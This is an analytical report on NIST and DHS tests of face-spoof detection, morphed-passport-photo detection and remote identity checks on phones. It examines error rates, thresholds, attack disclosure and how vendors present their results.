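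NIST chose the four partly because they had done well in this test, then measured the combination on the same pictures. The result therefore probably overstates somewhat how well the combination works, and a test on new attacks would be fairer. A buyer would also need licences for four products. Each took between 2.0 and 3.7 seconds per picture on NIST's server, so running them one after another would take about 11 seconds, although a bank could run them in parallel.

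Combining algorithms was less reliable in the evasion task, where NIST used a different group of four. It reduced the miss rate on type 4 attacks from 62% to 26%, but on zoomed photos the combination missed 15%, while the best single algorithm missed 6%. Adding scores can produce a worse result than a strong detector achieves alone if the other algorithms share a weakness.

Some algorithms did better with video than with stills, and others did worse. NIST had 747 videos, each with a still from the same session, so it could compare the two directly. To keep missed impersonation attacks at 1%, one Kasikorn Labs algorithm had to flag 19% of genuine users when given stills, but only 2% when given video. Kakao Brain's miss rate at 1% false alarms rose from 1% to 4% with video. Only 79 of the videos showed impersonation attacks, so a single video changes the miss rate by 1.3 percentage points.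 The larger improvements are probably real, but the small ones could easily be due to chance.

### Differences between demographic groups

NIST also checked whether the software wrongly flagged some groups of genuine users more often than others. It set each algorithm's threshold to flag about 3% of white men, then measured the rate for white women and for Black and Asian men and women. Results varied by algorithm, and Ngan and colleagues saw no obvious trend against any group.

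This is mildly reassuring about the technology as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular product is fair. If one algorithm flags too many Black women and another flags too many Asian men, both are unfair even though there is no overall trend. The groups also differed in size, from 9,265 pictures of white women to 665 of Asian men. Ngan and colleagues expected the uncertainty to be small even for the smallest group. At a true rate of 3%, however, 665 pictures would produce about 20 false alarms, and chance could move the measured rate to 2% or 4%. The analysis covered only genuine users, so it didn't measure whether attackers find it easier to impersonate members of some groups.

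### Should NIST have named all the attacks?

NIST originally planned to name none of the nine attack types. It wanted to encourage software that works against unfamiliar attacks and to discourage developers from tuning their products to the test. It also pointed out that real attackers don't advertise their methods. After seeing the results, it named the three types that several developers could already detect: printed and on-screen photos, flexible silicone masks, and protective face masks. It published error rates for the other six without naming or describing them.

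This rule makes sense because a full list would let a fraudster look up which attack the best software misses most often. Secrecy also keeps the pictures useful for later tests. A developer who knew what type 4 was could collect examples of it and raise its software's score without getting better at detecting other attacks.

The protection is limited, though, because all nine attacks are publicly known and NIST is withholding only how well each one works. A determined group could find that out by experiment, with some expense and risk of getting caught.

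Buyers lose useful information. A bank may read that CyberLink's algorithm missed 13% of type 4 impersonation attacks, but it can't tell whether such an attack takes ten minutes and a printer or several weeks and a skilled artist. It also can't tell whether its own staff would spot the attack in a manual review or whether another check would stop it. The US company Aware had the best result on the bank's measure for type 4 in both tasks, but it wrongly flagged about a fifth of genuine users. ID Tech Wire's *Aware Outperforms in NIST’s FATE Presentation Attack Program* noted that NIST had not fully disclosed the attack types.

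The rule also makes the software look better than the full results do, because NIST named only attacks that several developers could detect, and results for unnamed attacks are harder to describe. Biometric Update concluded that the best software was good enough for businesses to be confident that they were catching most spoof attempts. That may be true if most attempts are printed photos, but the test didn't measure how common each attack is. Ngan was more cautious in NIST's announcement of the results, *What's Wrong With This Picture?*, saying that some algorithms caught two or three types but "none caught them all".

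On balance, NIST had better reasons to withhold the pictures than to withhold every detail about the attacks. It could have published a rough estimate of the cost and skill each attack requires, which would have helped banks judge the risk without showing fraudsters exactly what to do. It could also have named the attacks in confidence to agencies and banks that use the software. Either option carries some risk of a leak, but under the present rule buyers get precise error rates for attacks they can't identify.

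### How close the test was to real use

*NIST Symposium*, a set of slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson of NIST's biometrics staff, distinguishes three kinds of testing. Technology tests run algorithms on stored images, so they are cheap, repeatable and fair to every entrant. Scenario tests put a few hundred volunteers in front of a working system in a purpose-built space. Operational tests measure the system in real use, but the tester may never find out which users were impostors. The 2023 test was a technology test, so it left out the live camera, the live user and any staff who deal with alarms.

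This is fairly realistic for some uses. A shop may take a passport photo with an ordinary camera and send it to the passport office, which then has only the picture to examine. Some border control points also send their images to a server for checking because the camera unit has no built-in PAD.

A banking app can use active PAD or a phone's infrared sensor, neither of which NIST tested. A vendor whose product depends on these could submit only software that analyzes images already captured, so its score may understate how well the full product works. However, NIST also did not test injection attacks, which Ngan and colleagues describe as a particular concern on personal devices, where software may struggle to distinguish a virtual camera from the real one.

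Not every missed attack would lead to fraud, because an attacker must fool both the PAD software and the face matcher to get into someone's account. A lifelike silicone mask that doesn't resemble the customer should still fail. Biometric testers have a separate measure for attacks that succeed at both stages, but the 2023 test covered only PAD. Similarly, a good matcher may still recognise a person whose disguise escapes PAD.

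### A snapshot from 2023

The results are now more than three years old, and face software can change a lot in that time. A chart in NIST's slides shows that one American developer's face-matching software wrongly rejected 28% of genuine pairs in 2017 but under 0.2% in 2023. Spoof detection may not have improved as quickly, and attackers also have better tools, so today's miss rates may not be lower than those of 2023.

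NIST planned to restart the test in the second half of 2025, with new datasets and help from other parts of the US government (Grother, 2025, *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*). As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have reopened the test or published a second set of PAD results.

Other organisations have produced newer figures. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has run its own spoof tests and plans to repeat them. *Mitek’s passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* (Jadhav, 2026), published in September, describes a benchmark for passive PAD organised by a university research centre. Neither test repeats NIST's, so their scores can't show how much the 82 algorithms have improved. By contrast, NIST has continued its test for morphed photos, and its *FATE MORPH*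 reports that results for another algorithm were added in January 2026.

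## NIST's continuing test for morphed passport photos

FATE MORPH, NIST's ongoing test, addresses passport fraud that uses morphed photos. Someone border police are looking for finds an accomplice with a clean record and a fairly similar face. The accomplice applies for a passport with a photo that blends their two faces, and if the passport office accepts the photo, both can use the genuine passport.

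A border guard who knows neither of the two people blended in a morphed photo sees an ordinary face that resembles the traveller, and software often does no better. Grother (2025), in *Biometrics for Digital Identity*, shows a morph that a leading face matcher accepted for both people. Two random faces would score that high in similarity less than once in two million comparisons.

In 2018 a German activist obtained a passport with a morph that included the face of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. Grother and colleagues also cite more than 40 cases that Slovenia had detected since 2020 and over 1,000 reported across the EU. Nobody knows the true total. Ngan and Grother (2025) point out in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that traditional border and immigration checks uncovered the known cases, so the count leaves out every morph that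 got past them.

### One photo or two

When someone applies for a first passport, the passport office usually has only the photo the applicant sent in. Single-image detection looks for traces of blending in that photo, such as uneven skin texture or odd shapes around the eyes and nostrils. These traces vary with the software that made the morph, and retouching can remove them.

Differential detection compares the passport photo with a live picture of the traveller taken at the border gate. A morph usually resembles the traveller less closely than a genuine photo would, whichever program produced it. Grother notes that the method fails when the two people blended in the morph look alike, and that it raises false alarms as people age. A passport office can also use the method for renewals if it trusts an earlier photo of the applicant.

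### How the test works

NIST opened the test in June 2018, and developers can submit software at any time. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) describes the entries as prototypes. The early ones came from universities, and companies joined later. NIST runs each entry on photos it withholds from developers, then updates its report and leaderboard. The morphs range from crude ones made with free tools to high-quality ones made with commercial software, and NIST keeps some of the morphing methods secret.

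The leaderboard uses two error rates, which are the equivalents for morphs of APCER and BPCER:

- MACER (morphing attack classification error rate) = morphs accepted as genuine ÷ all morphs
- BSCER (bona fide sample classification error rate) = genuine photos flagged as morphs ÷ all genuine photos

For each detector, NIST sets the threshold so that BSCER is 0.3% and reports the MACER.

Suppose a passport office receives 100,000 applications a year and uses a detector whose MACER at that setting is 30%, a figure invented for this example. The office doesn't know how many of the photos are morphs. Grother guesses that attackers of all kinds make up 0.01% or 0.1% of the users of biometric systems, so the table shows results for both.

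| Morphs among 100,000 photos | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 300 | 2% |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 300 | 19% |

Three hundred false alarms a year is a little over one per working day, which a small team could investigate. At a BSCER of 1% there would be about 1,000, or four per working day. Even with only 300 false alarms, most of the flagged applicants would be innocent, so the office can't treat an alarm as proof of fraud.

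### What the detectors catch

The July 2020 results were poor. At a false alarm rate of 1%, single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs. One from the University of Bologna missed only 5% of the morphs in one set, but NIST had made that set with a technique from the same university. Most detectors also flagged nearly every photo that had been printed and scanned, including the genuine ones, and many passport offices still rely on printing and scanning for postal applications.

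Detection has improved a lot since then. The table combines figures NIST published in August 2025, Grother's figure from May 2025, and the results that secunet, a German supplier of border gates, reports for its own entry. The last row comes from a talk Ngan gave in spring 2026, which Biometric Update covered in *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

| Detector | Kind of morph | False alarms | Morphs caught |
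|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-image | Made with software familiar from training | 1% | Up to 100% |
| Single-image | Made with unfamiliar software | 1% | Can fall well below 40% |
| Best differential | Various, from public and secret methods | 1% | 72% to 90% |
| secunet, differential | High-quality, made by hand | 1% | 82% |
| secunet, differential | High-quality, made by hand | 4% | 94% |
| secunet, earlier version | Various | 0.5% | About 80% |
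| A leading differential detector, 2026 | Overall figure | 1% | About 72% |

Most of these figures are for higher false alarm rates than the leaderboard's. At a false alarm rate of 0.3%, the same detectors would miss at least as many morphs and probably more.

For a passport office, the gap between the first two rows matters most. A detector that catches every morph from one program may miss most from another, and the office doesn't know which program a fraudster will use. If all 100 morphs in the earlier example came from unfamiliar software, a single-image detector might catch fewer than 40, even with 1,000 false alarms. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) still lists unfamiliar software as the main challenge for single-image detection. Scanned photos also remain a problem, and *Printed and Scanned* (October 2026) calls single-image detectors fragile on them.

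Differential detectors are more consistent, but they can also miss certain kinds of morph. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) tested one that caught all 40 morphs from each of two methods but missed 23 of 40 from a third. Its overall miss rate of 19% doesn't show that every miss came from one method. By the rule of three, the true miss rate for either of the other two could still be as high as 7.5%.

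It is unclear how much detectors improved between August 2025 and spring 2026. The 72% from Ngan's talk is no better than the bottom of the earlier range, but NIST had recently added morphs from two diffusion methods, a type of generative AI, which may have made the test harder. Ngan was fairly optimistic, saying that the best detectors were very close to being useful in practice and that agencies could start by running them in the background.

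The algorithm NIST added in January 2026 came from secunet. NIST has also opened a track for "demorphing", in which software tries to recover the original faces from a morph. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes a research version from the University of Twente that tries to reconstruct the accomplice's face. If this worked reliably, a border officer would have a face to investigate as well as a warning. But a plausible but wrong reconstruction could direct suspicion at an innocent person, so error rates will matter at least as much for demorphing as for detection.

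### Why better face matching hasn't solved the problem

Face matchers have become far more accurate since NIST opened the test, but not necessarily better at rejecting morphs. In the same talk, Ngan showed that the miss rates of five leading developers' matchers on ordinary photos had fallen markedly over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs had improved little, if at all. NIST measures this vulnerability as the share of morphs that match both contributors when the matcher wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people.

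More accurate face matchers tend to be more vulnerable to morphs. A good matcher has to recognise a traveller whose passport photo is nine years old or badly lit, so it tolerates fairly large differences between two pictures of one person. A morph differs only moderately from each contributor, so the same tolerance lets it through. Christoph Busch, a biometrics researcher, gives this explanation in Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets*. A border agency could demand a closer match, but it would then turn away more genuine travellers with old photos.

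Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna counts how many matchers each morph can fool, and with how many live photos of the same person. Franco's early results suggest that matchers are becoming more resistant, although morphs are improving too. NIST hopes that matchers able to tell twins apart will also reject morphs. That seems reasonable, since both tasks depend on small differences between similar faces, but matchers still distinguish twins poorly.

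### Advice for passport offices and border posts

NIST IR 8584, the guide that Ngan and Grother published in August 2025, explains how agencies can use detectors, starting with how to set the threshold. A passport office that thinks morphs are rare can base the threshold on the number of alarms its staff can investigate. In the guide's example, an office that can handle two false alarms per working day, or about 500 a year, can accept a BSCER of 0.5%.

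A border gate can tolerate fewer false alarms from a morph detector because its face matcher already rejects some genuine travellers. Ngan and Grother suggest making the matcher slightly less strict to compensate, although this would let through more ordinary impostors. Another option is to skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photos in person. This would be risky in the years after a country switches to in-person photos, because passports with older photos remain valid. The detector can be more sensitive for remote applications if a false alarm only means that the applicant has to visit an office.

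The guide also covers what to do after an alarm. At a passport office, staff inspect the photo and its file data, compare it with the applicant's earlier photos and search the whole database. In a renewal, a genuine photo should bring up the applicant's earlier photos with very high scores, while a morph tends to produce lower scores and may bring up two different people. If the photo still looks suspicious, the office rejects the application, keeps the evidence and asks for a photo from a trusted source.

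At a border, an officer takes a second, better live picture and compares it with the passport photo. For a genuine photo, the similarity score should rise towards the usual level for two pictures of the same person. If it stays far below that level and the passport is fairly new, the photo may be a morph. Fingerprints or iris images can help confirm the traveller's identity if the passport contains them.

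This is sensible advice, but two parts of it are hard to carry out. First, it asks agencies to estimate how common morphs are before they choose a threshold, and Ngan and Grother admit that this is hard to do without a detector. The background trials Ngan suggests could provide an estimate. Suppose an agency ran a detector that catches about 70% of morphs, investigated the alarms afterwards and confirmed 14 morphs. It could then estimate that there had been about 20 in total. The estimate would be too low if the detector caught a smaller share of real morphs than of NIST's, or if investigators missed some of the morphs it flagged.

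The second difficulty is that people are poor at spotting morphs. In a study reported by Biometric Update, untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of half-and-half morphs as pictures of the fraudster, and telling them about morphs improved this by only 10%. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard unless staff have other evidence, such as earlier photos.

Ngan and Grother consider prevention one of the most effective defences. If officials take the photo, the applicant cannot submit a morph. Norway and Sweden already did this in 2024, and Finland and France used certified photographers. Having officials take photos costs more and may force applicants to travel far, but it doesn't depend on recognising morphs made with the latest software.

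### A standing test or a single round?

FATE MORPH accepts entries continuously, so vendors can show improvements as they make them. NIST's 2023 test of face-spoof detection accepted entries for only two months, and a vendor that improved its product the following year had no way to show it. In 2020, the best differential detector in FATE MORPH missed at most 16% of morphs across six sets, with a false alarm rate of 10%. By August 2025, the best missed between 10% and 28% with a false alarm rate of 1%. The sets of morphs differed, so the comparison is rough, but a tenfold cut in false alarms is too large to dismiss. NIST can also add new kinds of morph as criminals gain access to them.

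The drawback is that developers learn from every result. The leaderboard breaks results down by kind of morph, so a developer can see where its software is weak, train it on similar examples and submit again. Hochschule Darmstadt, a German university, had ten new algorithms in NIST's updates between January and July 2020. This is normal research practice, but it gives a developer many chances at a good score. If NIST tested ten detectors on 300 morphs, and each had a true miss rate of 30% and made independent errors, the best would miss about 26% by luck alone. Versions of one program make many of the same errors, so the real effect would be smaller.

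NIST keeps the photos secret but names many of the morphing methods, so developers can learn which ones to prepare for. In the spoof test, by contrast, it withheld six of nine attack types, partly to prevent this kind of tuning. Training on a known method does make a detector better against that method, but a buyer may mistake the higher score for evidence of protection against morphs in general.

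A buyer should therefore give most weight to how a detector performs on morphs that NIST introduced after the developer submitted it. A continuing test can measure this whenever NIST runs existing entries on a new set of morphs, while a single round measures performance only once. A second test with different morphs would also help. BioLab, the University of Bologna's biometrics laboratory, runs an online benchmark that accepts software built to NIST's specification, so a developer could enter the same detector in both tests with little extra work. If the detector ranked near the top in NIST's test and near the bottom in Bologna's, the buyer would have good reason to suspect that the developer had tuned it to NIST's test.

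## US Homeland Security's tests of remote identity checks, 2023 to 2026

NIST's tests of spoof and morph detection run software on stored pictures. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also studied the earlier step, when a customer tries to photograph an identity card and their own face with a phone. It paid volunteers to do this in a laboratory and ran commercial products on the photos.

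The work began in 2023. US agencies were putting more services online while dealing with tens of billions of dollars in pandemic-related fraud, according to Federal News Network. Arun Vemury, who directs the department's Biometric and Identity Technology Center, wanted to know how well remote identity-check products worked and whether they suited government services. Vendors published accuracy figures but rarely tested against the same benchmark, so buyers could not compare them.

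DHS ran the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) in 2023 and 2024 and the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) in 2025, with results in early 2026. Both used the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory with rooms that staff can rearrange to imitate real settings. Each programme had three tracks, which match the steps of opening a bank account on a phone. The software checks whether the identity card is genuine, whether the selfie matches the portrait on it, and whether a live person is in front of the camera.

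| Step | Systems in RIVTD | Systems in RIVR | Met every RIVR threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Selfie matching | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Spoof detection, active | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Spoof detection, passive | 15 | 12 | 1 |

### What the first programme found

For the selfie track, 1,633 volunteers took selfies with three recent smartphones, some under supervision and some without. Vendors submitted their software, and DHS ran it offline to protect the volunteers' privacy. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that all 16 systems could process the selfies, but three failed on more than half of the identity cards. Rotated portraits were a common problem. When a system found the faces in both the selfie and the card, it usually matched them well, and the median system rejected about 0.2% of genuine pairs.

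DHS also checked whether the matchers accepted impostors at the rate they were supposed to, one in 10,000. Of 14 systems, four accepted at least three times as many and five accepted a third as many or fewer, so a buyer who asks for that setting may get a much looser or stricter system. Only one system met every benchmark. HyperVerge later identified itself as the vendor in Biometric Update's *HyperVerge only selfie biometrics provider to meet all RIVTD Track 2 benchmarks*.

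The document track used 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes. DHS never released the detailed results, but it reported that performance depended on the phone and the state that issued the card, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. DHS advised buyers to choose systems with error rates below 10%, and federal identity guidelines have since adopted that advice.

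In the spoof detection track, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that the active systems' error rates for genuine users (BPCERs) ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, so none met the 3% benchmark. Active systems failed for 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. An online benefits office using such a system would turn away older applicants about twice as often as younger ones.

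### Why three decent checks can make a poor service

A customer has to pass all three steps, so the errors compound. If each step accepts 90% of genuine customers and the errors are independent, about 73% pass all three. For 90% to pass all three, each step has to accept about 96.5%.

DHS analysed 3,024 combinations of the systems in its first programme. The median combination accepted 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use, according to SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026). Vemury said that 5% of the combinations verified at least 90% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

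These figures probably make the market look worse than it is. The number 3,024 equals 12 × 12 × 21, so DHS seems to have paired every document system with every matcher that could complete a comparison and every spoof detector. Few of those combinations are sold as products, and a competent vendor would not choose the worst parts. A study for another federal agency, which SAIC also cites, found that the median of five remote identity systems accepted 85% of genuine users. That is much better than 46%, but it still means rejecting about one genuine user in seven. SAIC, the contractor whose staff carry out the DHS tests, also offers testing as a service, so it has a commercial reason to stress how badly untested systems can perform.

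### Thresholds and goals in selfie matching

For the 2025 rally, DHS set a threshold for each measure, which is the minimum it considers acceptable, and a stricter goal for mature products. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* lists both for the selfie track.

| Measure | Threshold | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Selfies the software cannot process | 5% | 1% |
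| Identity cards from which it cannot extract the portrait | 5% | 1% |
| Genuine users it fails to match | 5% | 1% |
| Impostors it wrongly matches | 0.05% | 0.01% |

This time 1,632 volunteers took part. Ten of the 16 systems met every threshold, and five of those also met every goal. For processing failures and rejected users, DHS reported each system's worst result across the phones and issuing states. This is sensible for a public service, which has to work on the phones people already own, but it makes each result depend on fewer people. Paravision's worst figure for identity cards came from one failure in 298 cases, and three failures would have missed the 1% goal.

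The pass marks don't show how badly some systems failed. Three of them rejected more than half of the image pairs that showed the same person, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a scientist at SAIC, suggested that configuration or image processing might have caused this. If so, the results reflect how a vendor prepared its entry more than the quality of its face matcher, but a buyer could run into the same fault.

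One system succeeded in the first programme and five in the second, but the field probably improved less than this difference implies. Two other systems in the first programme failed only because they were stricter with impostors than DHS expected. The rally's rules would not have counted this against them, so it is fairer to compare three successes with five.

### The look-alike test

Testers usually measure false matches by comparing random pairs of people. Many of those comparisons are easy, such as a man of 70 against a woman of 25. A fraudster with several stolen cards would use the one whose portrait looked most like them. DHS therefore calculated a second false match rate from pairs of people of similar age and the same sex and race. For the median system, this rate was 11 times as high as the rate for random pairs.

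Suppose a system just meets the ordinary goal, wrongly matching one random pair of people in 10,000, but wrongly matches people of the same age, sex and race 11 times as often. Someone with 100 ID cards stolen from random people would have about a 1% chance of matching at least one. With 100 cards from people of their own age, sex and race, the chance would be about 10%, assuming independent errors. A bank could reduce the risk by limiting how many cards someone can try from one phone.

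Seven of the 16 systems had acceptable error rates on this test, and only three met the goal of staying below 0.01%. Paravision, an American face recognition company, was the only vendor to meet this and every other goal. Another vendor, Shufti, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people. This 0.02% rate was twice the goal, but Shufti presented it as evidence of strong resistance to impostors.

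Even this test may understate the risk. Two people of the same age, sex and race usually don't look much alike, but a fraudster can choose a card whose photo resembles them or borrow one from a sibling.

### Seven document systems, one clear success

The forgeries in the document track came from a laboratory run by Homeland Security Investigations, the department's criminal investigation arm. Microblink (2026), an identity verification company that took part, says the set included more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington DC, and thousands of fraudulent ones. Testers photographed the documents with several kinds of smartphone.

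The threshold was 10% for each kind of error. Microblink's system was the only one of the seven to meet it on every measure. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five systems accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine documents. The table lists three of the systems by the numbers DHS gave them.

| Entry | Genuine documents rejected | Fakes accepted | Sum |
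|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Microblink) | 3.15% | 0.88% | 4% |
| 5 (Incode) | 0.6% | 13.8% | 14% |
| 4 (unnamed) | Over 97% | Over 10% | Over 107% |

The sum quickly shows whether a system can tell genuine documents from fakes. A system that decided by tossing a coin would reject half of the genuine documents and accept half of the fakes, for a sum of 100%. A biased coin would give the same sum. Entry 4 did slightly worse than chance, and reversing all its answers would have improved it. A technical fault may well be the cause, but a bank that used the system in that condition would reject nearly all honest applicants and still accept some forgers. In *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), Microblink claims that nearly half of the systems did no better than chance.

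The choice between entries 5 and 6 is less obvious. If 100 of 100,000 applicants used forged cards like those in the test, entry 5 would refuse about 600 honest applicants and accept 14 forgeries, while entry 6 would refuse about 3,150 and accept one. Entry 6 would therefore turn away roughly 200 more honest people for each extra forgery it stopped. A bank that makes large loans might accept that, but a library that issues online membership cards probably would not.

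The task may also be hard because a phone photo leaves out much of the evidence. The testers used equipment that examines documents under several kinds of light to confirm which were genuine, and a customer's phone cannot do that.

### Three classes of spoof

The rally's final track tested spoof detection with 645 volunteers. Paravision's *Only Passive System to Meet All DHS RIVR PAD Thresholds* (2026) describes three classes of attack:

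- Class A takes little effort and includes printed photos and images on a screen.
- Class B takes moderate effort and includes masks and cut-out photos.
- Class C uses specialised hardware or other expensive methods.

Testers gave passive systems images they had already collected. They ran active systems through the whole process with live users, so they could also measure how long it took and how satisfied people were. Identy.io's system was in the active group because its app controls the capture, although the company says the product requires no gestures.

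Only one of the 12 passive systems, Paravision's, met the APCER threshold, with an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER of about 0.5%. Eight of the 12 met the BPCER threshold of 5%, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Most of the passive systems were therefore convenient for honest users but missed too many attacks.

Only one of the six active systems, from the French vendor Idemia Public Security, met every threshold. Identy's system stopped every attack and was the fastest, averaging about 18 seconds. It missed the BPCER threshold by about one percentage point, and only on iPhones. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) gives the system's BPCER on Android as 3.4%.

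DHS publishes each system's APCER for the worst kind of attack within the worst class, not an average across attacks, according to Incode, which entered both a passive and an active system. If a system stops every printed photo and every replay but misses 13% of one type of mask, its published APCER is 13%. This prevents an average from hiding a weakness, but a buyer still needs the full breakdown to know which attack caused the failure.

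The rates may rest on a small number of attempts, perhaps 60 for each kind of attack. One successful attack in 60 gives 1.7%, which matches Paravision's result, and two give 3.3%, which matches Idemia's. Eight give 13.3%, about the rate of the next-best passive system, which Paravision put at eight times its own. If there were 60 attempts, one successful attack separates Paravision from Idemia, and Identy's perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 5%, by the rule of three. The figure of 60 is a guess based on these percentages, and 120 would fit as well.

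Another reason for caution about a perfect score is that a vendor may not repeat it in the next round. Idemia's active system stopped every attack in the first programme, but the company's entry in the rally had an APCER of 3.3%. The software and the attacks may both have changed, so this doesn't show that Idemia's product got worse.

### What 4.8% and 3.3% mean for a bank

Idemia's active system refused 4.8% of genuine users (its BPCER) and accepted 3.3% of attacks (its APCER). At those rates, if a bank used it for 100,000 sessions, 100 of them attacks, the system would accept about 3 attacks and refuse about 4,800 of the 99,900 genuine users.

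The bank therefore refuses about 50 honest customers for each attack it stops, so a refusal, like a morph alarm, is weak evidence of fraud. The system in this example met every threshold, and the same calculation gives very different results for the two other strong entries.

| System | Genuine users refused | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Idemia, active | About 4,800 | 3 |
| Identy, active | About 6,000 | 0 |
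| Paravision, passive | About 500 | 2 |

Paravision's system looks much better here, but its test was easier in one respect because the testers gave it finished pictures, while the active systems also had to get a usable picture from a live person. Paravision's claim that its system is about ten times faster than Idemia's also rests on an unequal comparison. The 2.3 seconds is the time its software took to process an image, whereas Idemia's 23 seconds covers the whole transaction.

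Letting people try again would help genuine users. If errors were independent, only about 230 of them would fail twice with Idemia's system. The real number would be higher, because someone with an old phone or a dark room is likely to fail again for the same reason. Attackers would also get a second try, and about 7 of the 100 would succeed instead of 3.

The estimate of 3 successful attacks assumes that all 100 attackers use the method that worked best against the system in the test. If most of them hold up printed photos, fewer will pass. If some use injection attacks, the APCER does not cover them. The example also leaves out the face matcher and the document check, which would stop some of the remaining attacks but also reject more honest customers.

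### Phones, lighting and the way people take selfies

In its first programme, DHS tested passive spoof detection only on well-lit pictures that volunteers had taken under staff supervision. Customers at home have no staff to help them. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), the SAIC staff behind the DHS tests, together with Vemury, measured how much this difference matters.

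In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took pictures with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. An app guided all of them through a selfie without help from staff. About half also took supervised pictures in office lighting and in near darkness. Howard and colleagues ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to refuse 1% of genuine users. Customers were already using eight of the systems in 2024.

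The table gives the BPCER on each system's worst phone, for five of the nine systems.

| System | Office light, supervised | App, unsupervised | Near darkness, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Systems below 3% (of all nine) | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Systems C, D and G looked equally good in the office tests. In the dark, System C was nearly useless for iPhone owners but refused only 4% of Galaxy owners. The app hurt System D's performance more than darkness did. Only System G kept its refusal rate below 3% in all conditions.

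Howard and colleagues estimated the typical effect with a statistical model that allowed for differences between systems and phones. Near darkness multiplied the odds of refusing a genuine user by about four, and the unsupervised app roughly doubled them. The estimated BPCER for a typical system was 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with the app and 5.4% in near darkness.

Howard and colleagues write that phones mattered almost as much as the choice of vendor. That seems slightly overstated, since the spread between phones was about two thirds of the spread between vendors on the model's scale. The difference between phones is still large, and the study covered only three recent phones from well-known brands. Cheaper or older phones might do worse, and their owners may be the people who most need a public service to work.

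Some of the doubling between supervised and unsupervised pictures may come from differences in lighting and cropping, not from the lack of supervision. In the app sessions, the light was warmer and came more from the front, and the app cropped faces differently on different phones. The effect of darkness is more certain because staff supervised both sets of pictures in the same enclosure.

The study included no attacks, so a system that accepted everything would have had a perfect score. These results alone are therefore not enough reason to choose system G. But refusals can weaken security indirectly. If a bank's customers complain that the check fails in the evening, the bank may loosen the threshold, and the system will then miss more attacks, even in good light.

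### What the public learns when vendors name themselves

DHS publishes results under aliases such as PAD-A5. Vendors may reveal which alias is theirs, and those with good results tend to do so. In the selfie track, four of the five companies that met every goal had named themselves by March 2026, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Eleven of the 16 products did not meet every goal, but someone who read only the vendors' announcements could easily think that nearly all of them did.

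Vendors also choose what to mention. The table compares several announcements with the other published results.

| Entry | What the vendor emphasised | What other results add |
|---|---|---|
| Incode, document check | It caught fakes at the required rates | It accepted 13.8%, above the 10% threshold |
| Incode, active spoof detection | It met three of four thresholds | The fourth was BPCER |
| Aware, active spoof detection | It stopped all class A and B attacks | It missed the APCER threshold |
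| Aware, passive spoof detection | It stopped all class C attacks | It missed the APCER threshold |

Incode's claim in the first row, that its document system identified fraudulent submissions at the rates the programme's goals required, contradicts Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The article identifies Incode's system as entry 5, which missed the threshold for fakes but had the lowest rate of rejected genuine documents.

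Readers have to infer where Incode's and Aware's active systems fell short. Only two active systems, Idemia's and Aware's, met the BPCER threshold, so Incode's must have missed it. Incode's met the other three thresholds, so it was one of the three active systems that passed on APCER, along with Idemia's and Identy's. Aware's was therefore among those that failed on APCER. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's system stopped all class A and B attacks, so it presumably failed in class C.

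IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first for the accuracy of selfie matching, but the claim cannot be checked because the company gave neither an alias nor a figure. It might be the fifth company that met every goal, or it might have led on one measure and missed the goal on another. A week after publishing the announcement, the company revised its wording about spoof detection.

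DHS assigned new aliases for the rally, which also makes it hard to follow a product over time. Biometric Update worked out from the scores that PAD-A1 was Idemia's system in the first programme. In the second, PAD-A1 was Aware's. If a vendor did badly both times and didn't disclose its aliases, outsiders can't tell whether it improved.

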